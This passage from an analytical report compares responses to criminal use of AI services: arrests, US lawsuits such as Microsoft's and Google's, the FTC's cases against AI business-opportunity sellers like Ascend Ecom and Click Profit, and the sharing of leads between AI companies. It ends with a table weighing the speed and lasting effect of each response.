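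Arrests are harder to recover from, though they depend on the police where the organiser lives. Microsoft seized the websites of Fake ONNX, which sold phishing kits, in November 2024. Fifteen months later, an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison. Nigerian police made arrests linked to a similar service, RaccoonO365, within about three months of a seizure.

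US courts have also made it easier to begin a case against people abroad. In February 2026 a Manhattan judge ruled that Google had properly notified an alleged phishing group in China by electronic means (Brush, 2026, *'Baby Shark' Ruling Doesn't Stop Google Anti-Phishing Fight*). Another order barred members of an alleged Chinese text-message scam from using Gemini and other AI tools for it (Law360, *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*). Disobeying a court order is more serious than breaking a company's terms, but it may not worry someone who never enters the United States.

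### The FTC's cases against AI business sellers

The FTC acts for people who paid a seller and got much less than promised. In September 2024 it announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five actions over deceptive uses of AI. Three were against businesses that supposedly used AI to help customers earn money from online shops.

One was Ascend Ecom, which had operated under various names since 2021. It charged clients tens of thousands of dollars to open shops on Amazon and other sites, and had them spend tens of thousands more on stock. It promised that its AI tools would help produce a five-figure monthly income by the second year. The FTC alleged that almost no clients saw the promised gains and that the scheme had defrauded people of at least $25 million. The FTC also alleged that Ascend often broke its promise to buy back unsuccessful shops, and threatened to withhold the money from clients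 who posted bad reviews. A court temporarily halted the business and appointed a receiver to take control of its assets.

The FTC sued another seller, Click Profit, in March 2025. Click Profit asked for at least $45,000 to set up a shop and said AI helped it choose profitable products. According to the FTC, more than a fifth of its Amazon shops earned nothing, and another third had total sales of less than $2,500. For an owner in that third, even the most successful shop would have recovered only a small part of the fee:

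$2,500 ÷ $45,000 ≈ 6%

The true result would be worse, because the owner also had to buy the stock. The FTC put the total losses at $14 million or more. Amazon had blocked most of the shops for breaking its rules, which penalised the buyers while Click Profit kept selling.

The operators of both businesses later accepted permanent bans on selling business opportunities. Such settlements usually include a large monetary judgment, but courts often suspend the part that defendants can't pay. Refunds therefore depend on how much the FTC and the receiver can recover, and buyers may get back far less than they lost.

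The FTC can seek refunds in such cases partly because of its Business Opportunity Rule. The rule requires sellers to give buyers a short disclosure document at least seven days before taking their money, and to have written evidence for any earnings claims. It became more important in 2021, when the Supreme Court decided that the FTC could not obtain refunds under a more general power it had relied on for decades.

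These cases protect the buyers and, like the Koscot test, do not address harm that the buyers do to other people. If someone sold a course in making sexual images and told the truth about what students earned, the FTC's usual charge would fail. If the seller lied, the FTC could shut down the course, but refunds might go to students who had made the images. The FTC also enforces part of the Take It Down Act, but that part applies to platforms that fail to remove intimate images, not to people who teach others to make them.

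Still, an earnings case could be a practical way to stop a harmful course. Sellers attract students by promising them money, and an investigator can check those promises without finding a victim. The FTC can also act against one business instead of thousands of students, as long as it can reach the seller or the seller's assets.

### How a lead passes between companies

A lead from another company can help an AI provider find a network without searching through all its users. The tip about Poipet came from WhatsApp, a messaging service. In the Kenyan case, information from OpenAI, a rival AI company, led Anthropic to a political operation that was using Claude. Anthropic disrupted the operation and described it in its September 2026 report.

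Rival AI companies have good reason to cooperate in such cases because organisers often use several models. If OpenAI bans an account and tells nobody, the user can continue with Claude. But if OpenAI shares a distinctive website, script or false name, Anthropic can search for it and may find accounts that OpenAI could not have known about. Anthropic must then judge those accounts by what they did on its own service, because otherwise one company's mistake could lead both to ban an innocent person.

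Companies can also combine what they know by publishing it. In July 2026 Microsoft described how attackers were using hotel wifi systems to steal data and deliver malicious software. Anthropic later linked the method to a suspected Russian espionage group that had used Claude throughout its operations. Microsoft's report described the attack, and Anthropic could also see how the attackers had automated their work.

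Public reports reach every company at once, including small ones that nobody would think to contact, but they also reach the organisers, who can then change whatever gave them away. Sharing a lead privately keeps it from the organisers for longer, but outsiders can't check it for mistakes. Anthropic does both. It publishes technical identifiers for some hacking groups and says it shares other intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

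A company can share a useful lead without including much personal data or the users' full conversations. It sometimes needs to name an organiser, but rarely hundreds of recruits.

The law also limits what companies can share. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when a service may disclose the contents of users' communications, with exceptions such as protecting the provider's own rights or responding to a threat to someone's life. Congress passed the act in 1986, so it is uncertain how far it covers conversations with an AI model. The act is less strict about sharing account records, such as a sign-up date, with another company. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis for sharing personal data, which can include preventing fraud, and should share only what that purpose requires.

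Another US law, from 2015, gave companies some protection from lawsuits when they shared signs of hacking. That protection would usually not cover sharing a romance script or a job advert, so companies that track recruited scammers may face more legal risk than those that track malicious software, even if the scams do as much harm.

A company can sometimes use a lawsuit to obtain records that another company would not volunteer. Microsoft's discovery order is an example, although the Stored Communications Act generally bars private plaintiffs from subpoenaing the contents of messages from a service it covers. Leads are faster than lawsuits, but can still arrive too late. According to Microsoft's complaint, its AI service stored prompts for up to 30 days, and stored none for approved customers who had switched off abuse monitoring. If a lead concerned activity from two months earlier, Microsoft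 might have no prompts left to search.

### Comparing the four responses

| Response | Whom it reaches | How fast it works | Evidence of lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning accounts | Mostly recruits, or one operator's accounts | Minutes to days once the company decides | Weak. Alibaba and several scam centres soon resumed |
| Suing organisers | Organisers, suppliers and their websites | Months. Storm-2139 took nearly five to reach court | Mixed. Sign-ups fell after the Storm-1152 seizure, but Tycoon 2FA recovered within days |
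| Regulators' orders | Sellers whom the regulator can find and bring to court | Often years. Ascend had operated since 2021 | Permanent bans on the operators, but little evidence about whether copycats replace them |
| Sharing leads | Anyone the receiving company can identify | Days, if the records still exist | One disrupted operation in Kenya, with no measure of whether it returned |

The speeds of bans and lawsuits are not quite comparable, because a company can impose a ban on its own, while a lawsuit needs evidence that will satisfy a judge. A company can also limit the harm while it prepares a lawsuit. Microsoft was replacing stolen keys while it prepared the Storm-2139 case, so its customers did not have to wait for the court.

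The evidence of lasting effect is also uneven because companies choose what to measure and when. A 60% fall in sign-ups is a real result, but it covers one service and the period just after a seizure. To find out whether an effect lasts, a company could count the accounts that used an organiser's scripts or tools before it acted, then repeat the count after one, three and twelve months. It would need to ask other AI providers to do the same, since a fall on one service could just mean that the organiser had moved to another.

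The order of a company's responses can matter as much as which ones it chooses. If it bans every account as soon as it finds a network, the organiser may delete a website that a court could have seized, but people may lose their savings while the company waits for the court. On the first day, the company could copy the evidence, block the most harmful activity and pass on any urgent leads, then close the remaining accounts when the seizure takes effect. A few weeks' delay might be worthwhile if it produces a list of who ran a slow-moving course business, but it usually would not be for a scam that is taking money every day.
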